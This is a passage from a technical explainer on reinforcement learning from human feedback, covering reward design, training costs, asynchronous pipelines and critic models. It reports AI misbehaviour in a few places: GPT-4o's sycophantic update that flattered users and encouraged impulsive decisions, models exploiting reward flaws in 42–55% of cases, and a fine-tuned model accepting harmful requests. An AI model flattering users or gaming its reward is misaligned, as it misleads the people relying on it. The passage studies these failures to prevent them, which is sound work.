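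Yang and colleagues reused these terms for Nemotron-Cascade 2, but they left some conflicting goals out of the combined reward and trained on them one at a time. Training on strict instructions, such as a word limit, lowered the model's scores on human preference tests, while later preference training barely affected how well it followed instructions, so they trained on instructions first.

Some abilities still got worse from one training stage to the next. To recover them, Yang and colleagues used the strongest earlier version of the model in each area as a teacher, and trained the policy to match the teacher's probabilities more closely on tokens the policy had sampled. On the difficult prompts of a chat benchmark, this raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7. However, the 52 steps don't include the preference training that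 produced one of the teachers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Predicting the effect of a new reward component is much harder than adding one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed its system prompt on Sunday, 27 April, and began a full rollback the next day.

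OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

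Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a user insists that a three-day headache is only stress and, to use invented numbers, the main reward scores an honest answer 0.6 points above one that agrees with the user. Adding a signal that favours the agreeable answer by 0.4 points leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.2. A second signal of the same size has the same effect if the team tests it alone, but with both signals, the agreeable answer wins by 0.2. Tests of one change at a time can miss this kind of reversal, though the other changes in OpenAI's update weren't necessarily rewards.

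OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. These tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so they were poorly suited to finding faults that the ratings encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

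OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. A sycophancy test won't detect other problems, though, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything. Its account is also an early assessment, without published experiments that remove one change at a time, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy the new reward caused.

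### A reward for one personality spreads

The other well-documented case is less serious, but OpenAI traced it more precisely. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

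OpenAI then compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher. This figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI then reused some model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, which helped the habit persist. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also found too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

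OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. A word filter is also a narrow remedy, because someone has to notice each habit first, and it can remove legitimate uses, such as most of the mentions of frogs.

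OpenAI doesn't mention PPO or specify the exact form of the personality reward, so neither case is evidence against PPO or for dropping the critic. Both concern the choice of reward. Because the signals were separate, OpenAI could compare specific ones with the model's behaviour and, in the goblin case, remove a faulty one. But in both cases, a signal added for one purpose also unintentionally changed other behaviour. A team that adds a reward should therefore test the full combination of rewards, use measures that don't come from the same source as the new reward, and check behaviour in settings where that reward never applied.

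### Why some habits spread and others stay put

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in 120 fine-tuned models. They trained two small models to show four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under its training prompt than under others. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state.

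The further a prompt was from the model's default behaviour, the more a habit learned under it tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Habits learned under a prompt close to the default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread widely. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports a causal link. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step.

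On this account, the goblins may have spread because Nerdy was close to ChatGPT's default behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues did not test OpenAI's models. Their experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so they show how habits can spread once a model has learned them, whatever the training method.

Corrective instructions appear to have limits. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them under its default prompt. An explicit instruction to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model had accepted none.

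One proposed remedy adds a KL penalty during training to preserve the behaviour of a chosen reference persona. In a reinforcement learning test, ordinary training led the model to exploit flaws in its reward in 42–55% of cases, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty can only preserve behaviour that the reference already has, so a sycophantic reference would pass on its sycophancy.

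## What a training run costs and how it breaks down

The reference model and the reward model never change during a PPO run, so the hardware only has to hold their weights. Training the policy and the critic takes about eight times as much memory per weight.

### Memory for four 70-billion-parameter models

A frozen weight takes 2 bytes of memory in the usual 16-bit formats. A weight being trained with Adam, the standard optimiser, takes about 16: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a training system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, also keeps the gradients in 32 bits, for a total of 18 bytes.

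The table assumes 16 bytes, and 70 billion parameters per model unless it gives another size. The last column is the number of 80 GB processors needed to hold the total.

| Set-up | Policy (GB) | Critic (GB) | Reference (GB) | Reward model (GB) | Total (GB) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,120 | 1,120 | 140 | 140 | 2,520 | 32 |
| PPO, 7-billion-parameter critic | 1,120 | 112 | 140 | 140 | 1,512 | 19 |
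| GRPO with a learned reward | 1,120 | – | 140 | 140 | 1,400 | 18 |
| DPO | 1,120 | – | 140 | – | 1,260 | 16 |
| PPO with adapters | 151 | 151 | Shared with policy | Shared with critic | 302 | 4 |

The PPO total rises to 2,800 GB if each trained weight takes 18 bytes. These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results stored during training, and the cache the policy needs while writing each answer. Many systems also keep a second copy of the policy for generation, which adds at least 140 GB.

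The critic takes up 44% of PPO's memory and the learned reward model only 6%. Shrinking the critic to 7 billion parameters saves almost as much memory as removing it, though a small critic may predict less well.

Sharding splits the total memory across many processors without reducing it, and the processors then have to exchange pieces of the models at every step. Offloading moves part of the total to ordinary computer memory, which is larger but slower to reach. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source training system, lists a configuration that runs PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 A100 processors, which hold at most 1,280 GB between them. The models fit because the system moves Adam's share, 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, off the processors, along with the reference and reward models when they are idle.

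Adapters are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The last row of the table assumes that they amount to 1% of the model. Switching off the policy's adapter leaves the reference model. If the critic started as a copy of the reward model, switching off its adapter leaves the reward model, so two large models can serve as all four. Hu and colleagues warn that adapters can make the resulting model worse. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), cites tests on several tasks in which models trained with adapters remained competitive. A team would have to check whether that holds for its own task.

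### Where the time goes

Hu and colleagues timed each stage of PPO on Nvidia A800 processors. The figures are seconds per 1,024 prompts.

| Model size | Processors | Generation | Weight transfer | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 | 263 | 4 | 33 | 171 | 471 |
| 13 billion | 32 | 372 | 10 | 30 | 197 | 609 |
| 34 billion | 32 | 721 | 35 | 326 | 444 | 1,526 |
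| 70 billion | 32 | 2,253 | 112 | 323 | 1,801 | 4,489 |

Generation takes about half the time or more at every size. The policy generates one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model, while scoring and training can process all tokens of a finished answer together.

Generation and training suit different software, so most systems use a generation engine, such as vLLM, alongside a separate training engine. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that vLLM generated text 12 times as fast as a popular training library in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The engines also divide the model differently. Sheng and colleagues split a 7-billion-parameter policy across eight processors for training, and cut generation time by 60% by splitting it across only two for generation and running more copies in parallel.

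After every update, the new weights have to be moved from the training engine to the generation engine, a transfer of 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter policy. Sheng and colleagues report that this can take up to 36.4% of an iteration when the two engines use different processors, but in Hu and colleagues' timings it took only 2.5%. The share depends on the connections between processors and on how long the rest of the iteration takes. Sheng and colleagues reduce the transfer by arranging the model so that each processor already holds part of what it needs for generation. This saved up to 78 seconds per iteration with 70-billion-parameter models.

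### The bill for a whole run

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 256,000 answers. At the speed Hu and colleagues report for a 70-billion-parameter model, this number would take 13 days on 32 processors, or about 10,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $20,000, and more if the answers were longer.

Labels can easily cost more. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. At an assumed ten minutes per ranking and $30 an hour, the rankings alone would take 5,500 hours and cost $165,000. A team that uses AI judges avoids most of that bill but pays for the judges' computing time.

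Engineering time is harder to estimate. Sheng and colleagues' system has about 12,000 lines of code, though a team that adopts it can write the main PPO loop in eight lines. Finding stable settings can take far more computation than the final run. For *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used hundreds of thousands of processor-hours to compare training recipes for one 30-billion-parameter model.

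### Long answers and idle processors

Suppose 16 processors each write one answer to the headache question. Fifteen finish in 10 seconds, but the last answer includes long reasoning and takes 60. If training can't start until the batch is complete, the processors spend on average only 22% of that minute working. Adding processors doesn't help, because the model still has to generate the longest answer one token at a time.

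The simplest layout is colocation, in which all the models run in turn on the same processors. This avoids reserving processors for idle models, but a slow answer delays everything else. With separate placement, each model has its own processors, so the policy and critic can train at the same time, but the other models' processors sit idle while the policy generates answers.

Sheng and colleagues compared these layouts for PPO with models of equal size. Colocation was fastest on 16 to 64 processors. On 96 or more, dividing the models into groups was sometimes faster, because a fixed batch no longer kept every processor busy. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 processors, the best layout used 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models.

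Sheng and colleagues' system ran PPO 3.67 times as fast on average as DeepSpeed-Chat, which puts all the models on the same GPUs, and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which puts each model on separate GPUs. The comparisons used 2024 versions of the software and forced every answer to be the same length, so they did not measure the delays that long answers cause.

An asynchronous system removes the wait by generating the next answers while it trains on earlier ones. In Hu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter run, generation took 2,253 seconds on its own processors, while scoring and training took 2,124 seconds on others. If the two overlapped perfectly, an iteration would take about 2,365 seconds, including the weight transfer, instead of 4,489.

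Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured the gain on 16 processors with *Relax*, a system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens.

| Layout | Seconds per step | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Colocated | 225.9 | 15.9 |
| Separate, always waiting for the latest weights | 201.0 | 17.9 |
| Asynchronous, up to one version behind | 128.6 | 28.0 |

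Using separate processors alone saved 11% of the time, and letting the answers fall one version behind saved 43%. All three layouts reached the same reward. The asynchronous system passes answers on in groups of 32 as they finish, so one slow answer doesn't hold back the rest of the batch. A single setting limits how out of date the answers can be. When the generating copy falls too many versions behind, it pauses until training has used up older answers. In a second test, with a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and sound, the asynchronous layout took half as long per step as the colocated one.

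Some systems also interrupt long answers. *LlamaRL* (2025) stores unfinished answers and resumes them in a later iteration, so the end of an answer can come from a newer policy than its beginning. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training but still trains only on answers from the current policy. Lambert notes that fully asynchronous training makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres, because the system can copy the weights less often.

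### How stale the samples can be

A frozen reward model gives an old answer the same score as before. But the probability that the policy would write that answer goes out of date, and so does the critic's forecast of how the policy would continue from each point.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with a learned reward. They trained policies with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They had the policy generate between 1 and 64 batches at a time, then updated it once on each. With 64 batches, the last one came from a version of the policy that was 63 updates old by the time they trained on it.

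PPO did best when every batch was fresh. Generating two batches at a time worked almost as well, but results got worse as the number rose. Staleness mainly slowed PPO down. Stale runs reached about the same quality as fresh ones at a given KL divergence, but took longer. RLOO, which has no critic, also deteriorated, so the critic probably wasn't the main problem.

Online DPO tolerated stale answers much better and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. A larger policy also improved tolerance, but a larger reward model didn't. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the stalest run of online DPO came close to the best result.

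Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a real asynchronous system in which the answers were one update old. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO and a learned reward. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones in 57.2% of cases, exactly as often as with synchronous training, and the run took 38% less time. On school mathematics, the asynchronous run took 41% less time with no loss of accuracy. (The paper calls these runs 38% and 68% faster, but the second figure measures the gain in speed instead of the time saved.)

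This is good evidence that RLHF can use slightly stale samples. It is weaker evidence for PPO with a critic, because the PPO tests used only the smallest policy and simulated the delay. Sampling four summaries per post and training on the best and worst made the run 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but the policy drifted further from the reference model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which uses a training objective designed for stale data, reports a roughly fivefold speed-up over asynchronous DPO on preference tasks.

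Most newer tests use verifiable rewards and no critic. *Part II* (2025), on a system called ROLL Flash, found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did about as well as with synchronous training at both delay settings tested, 2 and 8. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, kept training stable with answers 128 steps old, but only after changing the algorithm. Stale answers need correcting weights, equal to how likely the current policy is to write an answer divided by how likely the old one was. As the gap grows, a few weights become enormous. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

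$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If eight answers all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 8. If one of those weights rises to 20, the effective sample size falls to 1.8, and that answer largely determines the update. Huang and colleagues found that a sharp drop in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates, and their method lowers the learning rate when this happens.

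The age of an answer in updates is an incomplete measure, because a large update moves the policy further than a small one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between copies of the weights. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, they found two regularities:

- The highest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/S$. If a run is just stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with a copy every 8 updates, copying every 16 requires about half that rate.
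- An unstable run collapses after a roughly fixed total of learning rate times updates. If it collapses at update 400, halving the learning rate either makes it stable or postpones the collapse to about update 800.

A run that keeps improving for longer after a cut in the learning rate may still be unstable. Song and colleagues recommend finding the limit with a few trials that use little compute, then checking the chosen settings over a full-length run. The numbers don't carry over between models, and "stable" in their experiments means only that the run ended without collapsing. They used GRPO without correcting for staleness, so better algorithms should tolerate more of it.

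Answers can also grow stale after they are complete. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that training continues both while the policy writes an answer and while the finished answer waits to be used. A team should therefore log how old answers are when training uses them, as well as the interval between copies of the weights.

### When the two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, the generation and training engines give slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they add numbers in a different order and often round them differently. Some teams also generate in an 8-bit format to save time while training in 16 bits. As a result, even a newly generated answer can be sampled from a different distribution than the training policy's.

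Zheng and colleagues separate this effect from staleness. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the policy as the generation engine runs it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same weights in the training engine, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy after some updates. Then for each token:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

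Suppose the generation engine gives "doctor" a probability of 0.25, while the training engine gives it 0.20 at first and 0.22 after two updates. The mismatch ratio is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, the staleness ratio is 0.22/0.20 = 1.1, and their product is 0.88. PPO software that recomputes the old probabilities in the training engine measures only the staleness ratio. This ratio always starts at 1, so the usual log looks normal even when the two engines' probabilities differ widely.

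Small gaps add up in long answers. The reward is for the whole answer, so an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual token-by-token update approximates this product by adding each ratio's difference from 1 to a starting value of 1. For a 1,000-token answer, the approximation gives 1.100 instead of 1.105 if every ratio is 1.0001, but 2 instead of 2.72 if every ratio is 1.001.

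One remedy is to multiply each token's update by the mismatch ratio, capped so that no single token dominates, and to clip only the staleness ratio. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, explain why the two ratios need separate treatment. If the mismatch ratio alone is 1.3 and the software clips the combined ratio at 1.2, it blocks the update for a token with a positive advantage before the policy has changed.

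Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. According to the RLOps survey by Zhang and colleagues, the developers of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, found that a mismatch between the engines was keeping the reward from rising. They traced most of the mismatch to the model's output layer, and learning resumed when they computed that layer in 32 bits. Liang and colleagues cite work that generates in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely than the more common BF16.

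Liang and colleagues also point out that even a corrected update might improve the policy in the training engine but make the deployed model worse, because users receive answers from a generation engine. Their method estimates this gap after each update and returns to the previous version if the estimate looks unfavourable. With 8-bit generation, the method improved average results for two models of up to 4 billion parameters.

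### Expert routing

Engine mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks (experts) for each token. A small rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, sending the token through different weights. Updates also change the selection, so expert selection affects both the engine mismatch and the staleness ratio.

Routing replay keeps the choice of experts fixed during an update. One version reuses the experts the training engine selected before the update, and another reuses those the generation engine selected while generating the answer. Both make the probabilities easier to compare, but they also train the model with experts its router might not select.

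Zheng and colleagues tested these fixes on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which they trained on 4,096 mathematics problems. To make the mismatch between generation and training severe, they generated answers in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit. Each update used 1,024 answers, and the policy generated enough for one, two, four or eight updates at a time.

| Updates per round of answers | Most stable recipe | What went wrong with others |
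|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mismatch correction, no replay | Without the correction, training soon collapsed |
| 2 | Correction, clipping, replay from the training engine | Without clipping or replay, training collapsed early |
| 4 | Correction, clipping, replay from the generation engine | The same, and replay from the training engine did not keep training stable |
| 8 | Correction, clipping, replay from the generation engine | Replay from the training engine did not keep training stable |

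With fresh answers, replay reduced the mismatch between the engines but didn't improve results. Its side effects were apparently worth accepting only when the answers were stale. Once training was stable, runs with fresh and stale answers reached similar peak scores. However, a version that divided each answer's update by the answer's length scored lower with fresh answers, even though training stayed stable.

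These experiments are among the most thorough on the subject, but they apply only to online sampling. They used an automatic check of the final answer as the reward and had no critic. With a learned reward and a critic, the same mismatch would still distort the updates, and other faults could distort them further.

Replay may matter less under milder conditions. In Relax, it reduced the mismatch by about 38% on another 30-billion-parameter model, but the reward rose just as fast without it. Replay increased the time per step by 1.9% in Relax and 32% in a rival system, so the added time depends largely on the software.

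### Reward scaling and other settings

The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, but the effect of PPO's settings depends on it. If a new reward model spreads its scores five times as widely as the old one, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy only a fifth as much, and the critic's squared errors become about 25 times as large. Hu and colleagues therefore normalise the reward, so that the settings have the same effect when the reward model changes.

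They also rescale advantages using the average over all processors, a detail that is easy to get wrong. Suppose one processor has answers with advantages of 2 and 4, and another has −4 and −2. Rescaling over all four gives 0.63, 1.26, −1.26 and −0.63. If each processor rescales its own pair, each pair becomes −1 and 1, so training discourages the answer with an advantage of 2 and encourages the one with −2.

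The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-answer token, which an answer that hits the length limit never produces. Giving all such answers a fixed low score is safer than trusting the reward model's output.

Most of Hu and colleagues' other precautions concern the critic. They freeze the policy at first while the critic learns to predict reward, and they set the critic's learning rate to $9\times10^{-6}$, 18 times the policy's. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with these precautions beat the fine-tuned starting model in 63.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 60.1% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the test doesn't show that PPO was better than DPO. It also can't show which precautions mattered.

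### Reading the logs

Hardware failures are usually easy to notice because something stops. In Relax, a failed critic can restart while the other models keep running, but a failed policy forces the whole run to restart from the last checkpoint. Sheng and colleagues' checkpoints include the policy, the critic, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, so that the run resumes where it left off.

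Faults in learning can go unnoticed for days while the processors stay busy. The RLOps survey mentions set-ups in which training appeared to run normally, but a mistake with adapters left the intended weights unchanged. It also notes that one symptom can have several causes. A fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, may only mean that the policy has become more confident for good reason. But in Zheng and colleagues' runs without a mismatch correction, entropy fell sharply as training collapsed.

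Clipping can also reduce entropy, because rare tokens reach the usual limit of 1.2 after a tiny gain in probability. A higher upper limit lets their probability rise further in each update, and Zheng and colleagues used 1.27. One study in the survey found that stronger clipping made the mismatch between engines grow faster, so tightening the clip is not always safer.

Changes in answer length can come from the scheduling software as well as the reward. A system that starts training as soon as enough answers are ready will fill its early batches with short answers, because those finish first, whatever the policy has learned.

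The table lists the most likely explanation for each symptom, along with a cheap check to make before changing any settings.

| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | First check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model climbs steeply | Rewards too large for the chosen $\beta$, or a flaw in the reward model | The spread of scores, and the text of the highest-scoring answers | Rescale the reward or raise $\beta$; repair the reward model if the answers exploit it |
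| Average KL estimate stays negative | The stored probabilities don't match the policy that wrote the answers | Temperature and other sampling settings, and the alignment of tokens | Use the same settings for sampling and for computing probabilities |
| KL divergence between the engines jumps | Different rounding or different experts | Both engines' probabilities for the same answers and weights | Correct for the mismatch, compute the output layer in 32 bits, or replay the routing |
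| Entropy falls sharply | Uncorrected engine mismatch, or clipping that holds back rare tokens | The KL divergence between engines over the same steps | Restore the correction, or raise the upper clipping limit |
| Answers keep getting longer | The reward model favours length | Scores of long and short answers of similar quality | Add a length adjustment to the reward |
| Answers suddenly get shorter | Long answers are arriving late or not at all | The number of answers cut off, dropped or postponed | Resume unfinished answers and balance the batches |
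| Clipped share rises | Stale answers, or too high a learning rate | Clipped share by age of answer | Copy the weights more often, or lower the learning rate |
| Clipped share stays at zero | One update per batch, which is harmless, or weights that aren't changing | The policy's weights before and after an update | Repair the adapter or gradient settings if the weights are identical |
| Critic error jumps | A change in reward scale, or a policy that is moving too fast for the critic | Predicted against actual rewards, before and after the jump | Restore the scale, or freeze the policy while the critic catches up |
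| Reward collapses after a long rise | Learning rate too high for the interval between weight copies | Age of answers and engine mismatch just before the drop | Return to an earlier checkpoint, reduce the rate or the interval, and test over the full length of the run |

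## Whether to keep the critic

In a PPO run with four models of equal size, the critic takes up 44% of the memory, and it is the reason for many of the precautions that keep a run stable. Teams accepted this while PPO was the standard method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model trained with GRPO and no critic, and open-source developers largely stopped using critics, as Wei and colleagues recount. During 2026, several groups re-examined whether to keep the critic. Nearly all of their experiments use online training with verifiable rewards.

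### Why developers dropped it

Removing the critic saved memory and simplified the software. Using a group average instead also added almost no computation in reasoning work, where developers were already sampling many answers to each question. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from Mistral AI, reports that for a question the policy gets right half the time, the average score of the other seven answers in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. In a group of 16, the standard error falls to 0.13.

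The critics were often poor. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a frozen policy with 8 billion parameters finish each of many partial mathematics solutions several times, and treated the share of correct endings as the partial solution's true value. They then trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the outcome. Every size ended with about the same error, and at any one size the error varied sharply between random seeds. The critics picked the better of two possible next steps 60% of the time and the best of eight 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight.

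Part of the case against critics rested on a rather coarse test. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek's comparison for long answers tried PPO only at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and the lower value gives the final reward almost no weight at early tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues tried $\lambda = 0.999888$, which gives the final reward a weight of about 40% at the start of an 8,192-token answer. This value did clearly better than $\lambda = 1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles, though with only two runs per setting.

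### What a group average gives up

Suppose an answer to the headache question lists the warning signs in its first sentence, tells the user to double the dose in its second, and wishes them well in its third. Because of the dosing advice, the answer scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average answer scores 0.5. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the warning signs and 0.1 after the dosing advice. The table treats each sentence as one step and ignores the KL penalty.

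| Sentence | Advantage from a group average | From the critic, $\lambda = 0$ | From the critic, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Double the dose | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Good wishes | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The group average penalises all three sentences equally. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic rewards the warning signs and gives most of the penalty to the dose. At $\lambda = 1$, it penalises the warning signs in this answer too, but most other answers that begin with them score well, so the sentence becomes more likely over many samples. The same happens with the group average. Its credit for single tokens is noisy but right on average, and a team can reduce the noise by drawing more samples.

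A group average also requires several answers to the same prompt. A batch of 128 answers covers 128 prompts with one answer each, but only 16 with eight each. In asynchronous training, the first seven answers in a group become stale while the eighth is being generated. Some settings also allow only one attempt, as when a real user asks a question once and reacts to a single reply.

### Repairs to the ordinary critic

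Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, supplied the repairs that most later work starts from. VC-PPO pretrains the critic on answers from a frozen policy, so that its forecasts mean something before the policy relies on them. It also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, with the critic's usually set to 1. VAPO adds a $\lambda$ that depends on the length of the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

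$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic's forecasts. The table shows how much weight the last token's prediction error, which contains the reward, has in the first token's advantage.

| Tokens | Fixed $\lambda = 0.95$ | Fixed $\lambda = 0.999$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 91% | 14% | 52% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 37% | 14% | 51% |
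| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 14% | 51% |

With a fixed $\lambda$, training relies less on the reward and more on the critic as answers grow longer. The adaptive formula keeps this balance constant.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (August 2026), Qi, Zhou and Lee looked for the remaining problems. They reused the earlier stability test on 1,460 solvable mathematics problems, this time with a critic, and limited each update based on how far a token's probability had shifted. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but broke down at 0.99, where the critic's errors reach the policy. They then changed one thing at a time.

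An ordinary critic ends in a linear layer that can output any number, and theirs predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 although every reward was either 0 or 1. They forced the raw output $z$ into the known range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, a raw output of 3 becomes 0.90. This alone made training stable.

They also found that a common diagnostic, explained variance, can mislead. It is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that the critic's predictions account for. With $\lambda = 0.99$ in the targets, explained variance rose almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unsteady. Those targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic was largely predicting its own output. Training the critic on the final reward removed the problem. A team that logs explained variance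 should measure it against the actual rewards.

The last fault was the usual practice of dividing advantages by their standard deviation. Once the policy has little left to learn, its advantages shrink, and the division scales them back up along with their noise. If the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.01, the division multiplies them by about 100. Without this rescaling, the policy learned the training problems about as well and overfitted less. On a larger dataset, the benefit was modest.

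Qi and colleagues then compared the full recipe, with one answer per prompt, against a group average over 16 answers, keeping the total number of answers equal. The full recipe did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better on one and matched the group average on the other. A critic with only the 2025 repairs did worse than the new recipe each time, and on one of the large models it stopped improving after 100 steps. The comparison equalised the number of answers but not the compute, since it left out the compute needed to run and train the critic.

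Evidence on pretraining the critic is more mixed. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it on their small problem set and used 15 warm-up iterations elsewhere, while other teams consider a long pretraining phase essential. The need for pretraining probably depends on how far the critic's initial predictions are from being usable, and a critic copied from a reward model starts with predictions that are far from usable.

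### Telling the critic what the policy doesn't know

A team discards the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the policy never gets. Such a critic is called privileged. Using it as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token being assessed. A reference solution, a marking rubric, and the other answers to the same prompt with their scores all meet this condition, but the text after that token in the same answer does not.

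Venkatraman and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter policy at $\lambda = 1$, where a better critic can only reduce noise. In a Sudoku task where the policy filled in one cell per turn, an ordinary critic did worse than the group average, perhaps because judging a half-filled grid nearly requires solving it. A critic that also received the solved grid did better than both. On a task about predicting what programs do, the ordinary critic again did slightly worse than the group average, and a critic that received the three other answers in the group and their rewards did better than both. With three runs per method, neither advantage is large enough to be conclusive, but training with the privileged critic produced the highest reward in all four experiments.

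The paper has a more cautious proposal for teams that already run GRPO. It mixes the two baselines:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,\bar r_{-i} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t})$$

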